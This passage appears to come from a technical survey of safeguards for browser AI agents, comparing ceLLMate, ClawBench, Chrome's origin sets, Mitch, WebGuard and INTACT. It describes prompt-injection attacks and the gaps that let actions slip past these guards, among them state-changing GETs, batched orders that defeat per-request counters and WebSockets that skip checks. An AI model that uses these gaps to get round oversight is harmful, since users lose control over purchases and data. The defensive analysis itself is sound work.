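ceLLMate uses a language model to choose the site and then the smallest set of policies the task needs. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a prompt injection on a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the result in a dialog, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. If a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" names no site, ceLLMate grants no permissions.

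While the agent works, a Chrome extension compares each request with these rules. A script on the checkout page passes the current total to the extension, because the page may have closed by the time the browser sends the order.

The total can be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out. ceLLMate reduces this risk with a small program that slows down rapid changes. The extension can also read the wrong number. In the published Amazon entry, it takes the amount from the fourth line of the order summary, which might hold a different amount if the shop added a line for a discount. ceLLMate recommends that sites give the total a fixed identifier in the page's code.

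### What the tests measured

To test ceLLMate, its developers wrote a sitemap of 51 entries for GitLab, starting from the list in GitLab's code that matches each kind of request to the function that handles it. The two test tasks, taken from the WASP benchmark, were commenting on an issue (GitLab's term for a bug report or similar entry) and upvoting one. ceLLMate correctly chose policies that allowed reading and writing issues.

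WASP also includes prompt injections, but they succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% of the time against the other models the developers tried. The developers therefore replaced the agent with 12 scripts that attempted the attackers' goals directly, as if the agent had obeyed every instruction. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, which tried, for example, to delete projects, create access tokens and add the attacker as a collaborator.

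This is good evidence that the blocking doesn't depend on the model. But every script used an action that the policies plainly forbade. An attacker could still have made the agent post private data in a comment, because the task required permission to comment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy matches what the user and the system need.

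The developers tested the choice of policies separately on 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites. Two researchers had labelled each task with the policies it required.

| Model | Tasks with exactly the right policies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 201 (96.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 204 (97.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 (99.0%) |

No model scored below 94% on any of the three kinds of site. The models did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a maximum price. On 32 shopping tasks, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases.

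Some errors only stop the agent from finishing, while others give it permissions it doesn't need. In one task, the user wanted to create a new wish list and add a sofa under $300 to it. The model gave the agent permission to create the list, but then mistakenly gave it permission to add the sofa to the shopping cart instead of the list. A careful user might catch this in the confirmation dialog, but the developers did not test whether users do.

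The extension also slows browsing slightly. Eleven page loads on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300, an increase of 7.25% to 15%. The added delay is less than 0.2 seconds per page, which a user would hardly notice compared with the time the model takes to choose an action.

### When a GET removes an item

ceLLMate's tests did not cover state-changing GETs or batches, so the following analysis applies its published design to shop.example. The shop could describe the cross beside each saved item like this:

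```
RemoveSavedItem    GET    /saved?remove=*
```

If the user's policy allows only viewing the list, the extension blocks the removal. A method filter would have allowed it because it is a GET request, and WebOperator would not have recorded a write. An agent sitemap can correct this misclassification, but only if its author knows that the request removes something.

Golinelli and colleagues found that some servers also accept a GET in place of the expected POST. A sitemap's author might not know this, and a sitemap that lists only the POST version would leave the GET version undescribed.

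A broad pattern can be worse than a missing entry. The published pattern for viewing the Amazon cart ends in an asterisk, presumably to accept any query string. If the shop's developer used the same style, the entry for viewing saved items would be:

```
ViewSavedItems     GET    /saved*
```

This pattern also matches `/saved?remove=17`. Unless a more specific entry took priority, the extension would classify the removal as a view and allow it. The developer should list the query parameters that viewing requires.

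When a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the result is the same as it would be without ceLLMate. The ceLLMate paper argues that this adds no new risk. That is true compared with an unprotected agent, but a user who has just approved a view-only policy may watch the agent less closely. Blocking every unlisted request would be safer, but it would probably break many pages because they constantly send background requests.

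A site's list of URLs would have only one entry for all GraphQL requests. ceLLMate can also match on the request body, so the sitemap could contain a separate entry for requests that call `removeSavedItem`. A simple text search for that name would miss the call if the client selects a stored document by ID.

ceLLMate doesn't check WebSockets, connections that stay open so that a site and a browser can exchange messages without a new HTTP request each time. Many sites use them for live updates, often in formats of their own. If shop.example removed items through such a message, the extension would have no request to block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists "complete mediation" among its principles, meaning that a monitor must check every request and leave no way around the check. Unlisted requests and WebSockets are both ways around ceLLMate's.

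### Two orders in one request

A limit of $50 per order doesn't stop an agent from spending more in total. ceLLMate gives the example of an agent that checks out two carts of $49 each. To prevent this, a policy can use ceLLMate's optional counter to allow a checkout under $50 only once, and the extension then blocks the second order.

The counter counts matching requests. Suppose shop.example also lets customers check out several carts together:

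```
POST /orders

{"orders": [ {"cart": "a7", "total": 49},
             {"cart": "b2", "total": 49} ]}
```

The extension counts one request, so the counter doesn't stop the second order. Whether the price limit does depends on the total that the sitemap's author chose:

| Total that the extension reads | Result of the $50 check | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| The amount on a page that shows only the first cart | 49, passes | $98 |
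| The first total in the body | 49, passes | $98 |
| The sum of all totals in the body | 98, fails | nothing |

In the first two cases, the two carts defeat the limit again, even though the developers introduced the counter to prevent this. If a policy allows n requests, each request holds up to k orders, and each order costs up to L dollars, the agent can spend

```
n × k × L
```

dollars. With one permitted request, a $50 limit and 40 orders in the request, that is $2,000.

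Matching on the body can help here. A sitemap entry could match only requests with a single order, but a request with two would then match no entry and could go through under the fallback. The sitemap therefore also needs an entry that covers every other request to `/orders`, and the policy has to forbid those requests. Alternatively, the policy could add up the totals and count the orders. ceLLMate's conditions are short JavaScript functions, so this should be easy once whoever writes the policy knows that the shop accepts several orders at a time.

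An agent that only clicks would send such a request only if the shop's page were built to send one, but a hijacked agent that can run scripts on the page could write its own.

The counter can also block a legitimate purchase. If the shop declines the user's card, no order goes through, but the extension has already counted the request and blocks the next attempt. A $50 spending limit on the card would prevent both this problem and the double order.

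### How ClawBench blocks the final request

Most earlier benchmarks for web agents either used copies of websites or asked agents only to find information. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test purchases, bookings and job applications on live sites, where layouts change and bot checks get in the way. They wrote 153 tasks for 144 sites and blocked the step that would finalize each task.

For each task, a person first completed the steps in a recorded browser and identified the request that would submit the order or application. A rule for buying a lamp at shop.example might be:

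```
task:             order one lamp
block:            POST /orders
required fields:  item, quantity, address
```

When an agent's browser sends a matching request, ClawBench saves the body for grading and blocks the request before it reaches the shop. It lets all other requests through. ClawBench needs to recognise only one kind of request per task, whereas ceLLMate has to distinguish many. Blocking that request also stops every order in it, however many it contains.

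ClawBench blocked the marked request in all 153 human runs and never mistakenly blocked page navigation. But the annotators had identified each request during a human run of the same task, so the result mainly shows that the mechanism works when someone follows the expected route.

There is less evidence from agents, which may take other routes. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on each of the 153 tasks, for 1,224 runs in total. Only 111 runs, covering 35 tasks, triggered the block. No agent triggered it on the other 118 tasks, so the rules for those tasks weren't tested by agents.

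The models passed 215 runs, almost twice as many as triggered the block. Part of the difference probably comes from the grading rules, which accept some runs that stop before the final request, for example when a site asks for a phone number the agent doesn't have. Some final requests may also have gone through because they didn't match the rule meant to block them.

ClawBench also blocked at least one request too early. While Claude Sonnet 4.6 was typing a delivery address at a cosmetics shop, the page sent a draft of the order with the street, city and phone fields still empty. The draft matched the rule for the final request, and the run ended in the middle of the address. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent failing to submit the order. But ClawBench ends a run when it intercepts a final request, so the early block may have caused the failure.

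A rule that required completed fields would have let the draft through, but it could also let real submissions through. In a food delivery task, the agent's final request lacked a required cart ID. If the block depends on such a field, a request without it can reach the live site. Blocking by URL and method and using the fields only for grading would be safer, even if it causes more false alarms.

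A later version of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* describes a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. Grading first checks whether the agent's final request matched the expected URL and method, and then a language model judges whether the request's contents did what the user had asked.

### What can still change before the block

Zhang and colleagues call their protection a "task-scoped safety envelope". It covers the final request they marked for each task, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the browsing has no side effects. An agent ordering a lamp at shop.example might send these requests:

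| Request | ClawBench | What remains at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| POST `/account` | lets it through | a new account |
| POST `/address` | lets it through | a stored address |
| GET `/cart?add=lamp` | lets it through | a lamp in the cart |
| POST `/orders` | blocks it | no order |

One such change happened in a task on the scheduling site Doodle, where Qwen 3.5 created an account before ClawBench blocked its request to create a poll. The instructions to the agents explicitly allowed new accounts, and the researchers supplied invented personal details and disposable email addresses. An unused account does little harm, but creating one still changes the site's data.

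ClawBench excludes tasks with more than one irreversible step. For example, an agent asked to buy a gift voucher and send its code to a friend can't send the code until it has bought the voucher. If ClawBench blocks the purchase, it can't test the message, and if it allows the purchase, the user pays. Zhang and colleagues also excluded real payments without a safe place to stop and account changes they couldn't control.

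The protection can also fail if the agent switches sites. When a bot check kept GLM-5 out of Zillow, it went to another rental site, viewit.ca, but submitted nothing there. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attempt at a Zillow application that became a contact message on viewit.ca. A block on Zillow's URL wouldn't match a request to viewit.ca, so the message could reach a real landlord. ceLLMate handles this better because by default it blocks sites unrelated to the user's task.

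To find out what else had gone through, Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests other than the marked ones:

| Apparent purpose | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising | 57.1% |
| Bot checks and GraphQL reads | 41.5% |
| Login | 0.7% |
| Shopping cart or session | 0.2% |
| Form validation | 0.2% |
| Contains a word such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

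They inspected the 464 requests in the last group by hand and found that none completed an irreversible action. The table also shows that holding every POST for approval would be impractical in a browser, because the user would mostly be reviewing requests for advertising and bot checks.

But the audit didn't cover GET requests, so it couldn't find a state-changing GET such as the one that adds the lamp. It could also have missed a POST that wrote data but contained no suspicious word. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check the live sites' databases for such changes.

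### Chrome's read-only and read-writable sites

Google restricts its Chrome agent by site. It launched the agent, auto browse, on January 28, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published the month before, describes the agent's safeguards. One of them, Agent Origin Sets, limits which origins the agent can use for a task. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, and often corresponds to one website.

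For each task, a component that sees no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent can read content from origins in the read-only set, and it can also click and type on those in the read-writable set. This is mainly meant to stop a hijacked agent from taking private data from one site and entering it on an unrelated one.

"Read-only" here describes how the agent can use a page, not what the server does. If the agent opens `/saved?remove=17` on a read-only origin, the browser still sends a GET request, which could make the shop remove the lamp. Chrome also restricts URLs written by the model to known, public ones, because an invented URL could carry private data. The removal URL probably isn't public, so this check might prevent the removal too.

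On a read-writable origin, however, the agent can click the cross. Code from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, allows navigation within the same origin unless a list of URLs blocks it. The code ignores the request's method and body. It also checks only navigation of the main page, so it wouldn't examine a batch of removals that a script sends in the background.

Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. A separate file from Chromium (2025) contains switches that turn navigation checks on or off and can widen some of them from an origin to a whole site, so the public code isn't enough to determine which checks a particular user has.

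Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested Chrome and six other browsers with AI features around the time of the launch. They found that Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for a cross-origin attack if a prompt injection succeeded, but they demonstrated a complete attack only on ChatGPT Atlas. At that time, separation between sites in Chrome depended partly on the model resisting the injection.

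Chrome has other checks for actions within a permitted site. A second model, which receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page's unfiltered content, can reject actions that don't fit the user's goal. Parker also wrote that the agent would try to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote more firmly in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. In Parker's example, the agent adds T-shirts to a cart by itself and stops at the payment page. Removing a lamp from a saved list might not be serious enough to trigger a pause.

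The three systems would treat the shop's difficult requests differently:

| | ceLLMate | ClawBench | Chrome's origin sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to decide beforehand | what each kind of request does | which request completes the task | which origins the task needs |
| GET that removes a saved lamp | blocks it if the sitemap describes it and the policy forbids it | lets it through unless it is the marked request | let it through if the agent may click at the shop |
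| POST with two orders | may count it as one | blocks both if the request matches | leave it to the other checks |

ceLLMate's developers call Chrome's division coarse, and it is too coarse to enforce a request like "look at my saved items but don't remove any". But Chrome can apply it to any site without the site's help, while ceLLMate needs an accurate sitemap for each one. A browser could use both, limiting an agent to the relevant origins and then, where a site publishes a sitemap, to the requests the task needs.

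## Mitch, WebGuard and INTACT: classifying requests and page actions by their effect

ceLLMate only works well on sites whose requests someone has described in advance. A classifier can give a verdict on any site, because it predicts an effect from things it can observe, such as the words in a URL or the label on a button. Mitch, from 2019, classifies HTTP requests in this way, and WebGuard, from 2025, classifies actions on a page. INTACT, a research system from October 2026, relies less on prediction and limits each step by what a page element can do and who created it.

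### Mitch: finding requests that need protection

In *Mitch*, Calzavara, Conti and colleagues (2019) set out to find CSRF vulnerabilities without access to a site's source code. A tester first has to know which requests need protection. They called a request sensitive if it causes a security-relevant change on the server and is made in a registered user's logged-in session. They considered only changes visible in the browser, such as a new item in a cart.

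The Mitch dataset comes from 60 popular websites, where researchers opened accounts, used the sites' features and labelled the resulting requests by hand. All PUT and DELETE requests were sensitive and all OPTIONS requests were insensitive, so they kept only GET and POST requests. That left 5,828 requests, of which 939 were sensitive. About 30% of the POST requests and 5% of the GET requests were sensitive.

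The classifier describes each request by 49 features. Five concern its structure, such as its length and number of parameters. Another 42 record whether any of 21 words, including "delete", "add" and "pay", appears in the path or in a parameter's name. The last two record whether the method is GET or POST. For the shop's removal link, some of the features would be:

```
GET /saved?remove=17

number of parameters:            1
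"remove" in a parameter name:    yes
"delete" in the path:            no
method is GET:                   yes
```

The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Calzavara and colleagues tested it on 583 held-out requests, about 94 of them sensitive, and compared it with two simpler rules from earlier tools. Recall is the share of sensitive requests that a rule flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The counts below are estimates calculated from the published rates.

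| What the rule flags | Recall | Precision | Sensitive requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every POST | 89% | 30% | 10 | 195 |
| Every POST, and every GET with parameters | 97% | 20% | 3 | 365 |
| Requests chosen by the random forest | 67% | 78% | 31 | 18 |

The rule that flags every POST, a method filter, missed about one sensitive request in nine, all sent by GET, but the random forest missed three times as many. Calzavara and colleagues preferred the random forest because it had the best balance of precision and recall, which makes sense for a tester who has to investigate every flag. For someone supervising an agent, the cruder rule would have been safer, because a missed write usually does more harm than a false alarm.

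Flagging GET requests with parameters resembles Google's rule of not prefetching links with a question mark. This check caught most of the sensitive GETs that the method filter missed, but the test set contained only about ten, so the evidence is weak.

The finished tool uses two test accounts. The tester browses a site with one account, and Mitch resends the sensitive requests from outside the site while the tester is logged in to the other. If the responses are similar, a forged request probably works. On 20 websites, Mitch reported 47 possible vulnerabilities, of which 35 were real. On one site, an attacker could change the email address of a user's account and then reset the password. Two sites put CSRF tokens in vulnerable requests but didn't properly check them.

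The researchers checked the remaining requests manually and found seven vulnerabilities that Mitch had missed. In four of these cases, the server sent an empty response whether or not the operation succeeded. Uniform responses caused the same difficulty for MIDE.

Calzavara and colleagues designed the classifier for testing, not to resist manipulation. A tester who suspects a mistake can repeat the scan, but if a supervisor misses an agent's write, the server has already changed the data.

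### WebGuard: rating an action before the click

A guard that works on the page can also use what the user would see. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, had trained annotators explore 193 real websites in 22 subject areas and rate 4,939 actions:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that change nothing lasting | Following links between pages, typing a review without posting it |
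| Low risk | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| High risk | Significant or irreversible effects, possibly on others | Posting a review, deleting an account, sending an email |

Removing a lamp from a saved list would probably count as low risk. Users can set the guard to pause for low-risk actions or only for high-risk ones. If it pauses only for high-risk actions, it would let the agent click the cross.

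The definition of "safe" includes following links, much like WebOperator's rule. Annotators could give a link a higher risk rating if they noticed that it changed something. But they carried out uncertain actions only when necessary, and they labelled all unmarked actions "safe". A state-changing link they overlooked would therefore enter the training data as safe.

The researchers tested existing models, then trained small open models on part of the data. The table gives recall on high-risk actions for OpenAI's o3 and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training. For o3, it shows the better result from two input formats.

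| Source of the test actions | o3 | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited websites | 31.2% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Subject areas absent from training | 38.7% | 22.3% | 66.8% |
| New websites in familiar subject areas | 50.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Websites seen in training | 42.9% | 20.2% | 83.2% |

Training helped a lot, but the model still missed a third of high-risk actions in unfamiliar subject areas. Zheng and colleagues considered even 95% recall too low for actions such as payments, because the model would miss one in 20.

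Overall accuracy can hide such misses. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was usually more accurate but usually recognised fewer high-risk actions. Models also overestimated risk. One rated a "Checkout" button as high risk because of its label, although clicking it didn't necessarily place an order.

These models are now old, but newer ones also have trouble predicting effects. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on questions such as which screen follows an action. The best scored 60.4 on the benchmark's own scale, and larger models weren't reliably better. The questions were about visible changes, which should be easier to predict than changes on a server.

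In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards that predict an action's consequences and send risky actions back to the agent for revision. In digital workflows, all four agents followed the safety rules better with such a guard. GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3, but its task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. The guard also increased average token use more than sixfold. In simulated household tasks, three of the four agents completed fewer tasks safely with the guard.

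Zhao and colleagues also found that predictors could be quite accurate overall and still miss many risks, because most actions are harmless. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so the agents may have benefited partly just from having to reconsider an action.

### INTACT: what an element can do and who created it

Most web agents give their model the whole page at once, so text in an advertisement can cause it to press one of the site's own buttons. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, which gives the model one page element at a time, along with the user's task and a log of earlier steps, but not the text of other elements. The model then decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select something.

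Code outside the model then checks whether the element supports that step. A click on a plain paragraph fails this check, regardless of its text. The code also asks the user before acting on any element that a third party created or changed. To identify these elements, INTACT records which script wrote each part of the page. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements, mostly because third-party scripts had written them into the site's own page.

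INTACT's taxonomy lists thirteen effects that using an element can have, in three categories:

| Category | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local change | Choosing an option, changing the page, writing to browser storage | The browser can restore the earlier state if it has a record of it |
| External effect | Sending a request, fetching a resource, handing a link to another program | Nobody can recall what has left the browser |
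| Undetermined | Submitting a form, opening a page, running a script | The effect may stay in the browser or reach a server |

The taxonomy counts every sent request as an external effect, even a fetch that only reads, which avoids the mistake of treating GET as harmless. But it doesn't distinguish reads from writes on the server, so links to `/saved` and `/saved?remove=17` get the same labels. Iqbal leaves questions such as whether a request amounts to a purchase to a separate layer.

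To test INTACT, Iqbal instructed GPT-6 Luna to follow any instructions it found on a page, as a completely misled agent would. Iqbal added one attack to a copy of each of 1,091 real pages. A conventional planner, which received the whole page, followed 797 of the attacks (73.1%). With INTACT's planner, 140 (12.8%) got through, and each of these led at most to a request for the user's consent.

In 132 of those 140 cases, the attacker asked the agent to use an element the attacker had created, often a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. Iqbal did not test how users would answer the approval prompts. Some would probably approve a button called "Continue", so the prompt should also name the company that created the button.

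Planning one element at a time makes some tasks harder, such as comparing prices. A language model compared both planners' plans for the 1,091 tasks without the attacks. On 40 tasks (3.7%), it found only the conventional plan suitable. Iqbal uses this figure to measure how many tasks INTACT disrupts. The true figure may be higher, because the model couldn't decide on about a third of the plans and nobody carried out any of the plans. The model also rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. INTACT increased the median planning time from 2.5 to 83.2 seconds. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds.

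### A link from the site itself

INTACT assumes that the first party, the site the user is visiting, is honest. The cross beside the lamp comes from shop.example's own page, so under the published design the agent could click it without asking the user. Iqbal's attack tests did not cover an agent that clicks such a control by mistake, without being attacked.

INTACT's isolation would help if a review falsely said that the cross opened an item's price history, because the model wouldn't receive the review when classifying the cross. It would receive the link's address, which contains the word "remove", but not text elsewhere on the page that might explain the cross.

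A review that contains its own link is a harder case. If the shop's server delivers the review as part of the page, INTACT treats the link as the shop's, although a stranger wrote it. The agent could then follow it without the user's consent. The shop can prevent this by removing links from reviews. A version of INTACT that recognised customer content could also require the user's consent before the agent uses such links.

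INTACT could instead ask for consent before every step with an external effect, including steps on the site's own elements. In Iqbal's test without attacks, such first-party steps made up 46% of the 3,466 planned steps, or about three for every two tasks. Under the present rule, by contrast, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would need no consent. A sitemap like ceLLMate's could identify the first-party requests that change state, so INTACT would need to ask only about those.

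### Why a request alone can mislead a classifier

Consider this request to two different shops:

```
GET /saved?item=17
```

In response to the same request, one shop displays the item, while the other removes it from the saved list, or puts it back if it is already gone. A classifier that receives only the request must label both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. If 3% of servers write data in response to such a request, "read" is the most accurate label, but the classifier then misses all the writes on those servers. More training examples of the same kind can't fix this, because the missing information is in the server's code.

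Waghmare and Sufi give a similar example from databases. A command that begins with `SELECT`, which normally reads data, can call a function that changes data. They propose declaring each tool's effect in advance, with separate rules for different arguments, and treating undeclared tools as irreversible.

Declarations can also be wrong. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI assistance and agreed with only 75. A site's developers should therefore test whether each operation declared as a read changes the database, and enforce the declaration by running the operation with a database login that has no write permission.

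A guard that examines only a button can also misjudge a click, because the result can depend on the state of the page. *Before Acting, Change the State* describes clicks that fit the user's task but, because of that state, also have an unwanted effect. An "Order" button might also buy insurance if the shop has already ticked that option. The guard should therefore check the form's current values as well as the button's label.

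Names can mislead a classifier because developers, and sometimes attackers, choose them. If a shop used `/saved?drop=17` to remove an item, the address would contain none of Mitch's 21 words. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, measured how poorly names transfer between settings. They built a simple rule that memorised whether each tool was usually safe or unsafe. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.901 when the training data covered the same subject areas as the test data, but 0.495 in new subject areas.

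They also replaced tool names with meaningless labels and kept the descriptions and arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5's blocking rate then rose by 11.5 percentage points, and all the additional blocked actions were labelled safe. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose by about one point. Developers should test a classifier on unfamiliar sites and repeat the tests with neutral names. When the classifier is in use, the supervisor should find out which function the server will run and look up that function's declared effect.

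Neither "read" nor "write" correctly describes a batch with three reads and one removal. A classifier might label it a read because most of its calls are reads. The supervisor should classify each call separately and treat the request as seriously as its most serious call.

### What a 2% miss rate means

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of writes and its errors are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that it recognises all of 100 writes is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one miss is

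```
1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87
```

or about 87%. Here is the same calculation for other miss rates:

| Writes missed | At least one miss in 10 writes | At least one miss in 100 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The trained WebGuard model missed 9.8% of high-risk actions on new websites in familiar subject areas. To keep the chance of missing any of 100 writes to 5%, a classifier could miss only about one write in 2,000.

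Errors are often correlated, even without an attacker. If an agent removes 100 items from the same saved list, it sends 100 nearly identical requests, and the classifier will probably classify all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance of any miss is only 2%, but a miss means that all 100 removals go unnoticed. The expected number of misses is two, the same as with independent errors.

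The average is even less useful when there is an attacker, because it describes ordinary requests and an attacker can choose unusual ones. Once an attacker finds a kind of write that the classifier misses, the miss rate for that attacker's requests can approach 100%, even though it is still 2% in the developer's tests. Attackers can also try again. Iqbal reran the conventional planner twice on each of 20 pages where it had not followed an attack, and it followed the attack at least once on 18 of them.

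A second classifier may help less than expected. Two classifiers that each miss 2% of writes would together miss 0.04% if their errors were independent. If both rely on the same words in the URL, they could miss the same writes and together still miss 2%.

Test results from one agent may also not hold for another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Matters* that whether attacks on web agents succeeded depended on the model, the software around it and the combination of the two. Across the open-source systems they tested, 32.55% of attacks succeeded. Developers should therefore measure a classifier's errors in the system they plan to use, and back up the classifier with a different kind of check, such as a server-side limit on removals per hour.

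False alarms are also a problem. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which 20 write data. Approving every request, at ten seconds each, would take the user almost three hours. A classifier that catches 98% of writes and wrongly flags 5% of reads would reduce the prompts to about 69, but 49 of those would be for harmless reads. The user may then start approving prompts without reading them. If the user stops only half of the unwanted writes that the classifier flags, the classifier and user together stop 49% of unwanted writes rather than 98%.

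*OSGuard* (2026) is a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers. When its guard rejects an action, it sends the objection to the agent instead of the user, and the agent proposes another action. This spares the user some prompts but gives a misled agent more chances to find a harmful action that the guard allows. After a few rejections, the guard should stop the task and ask the user.
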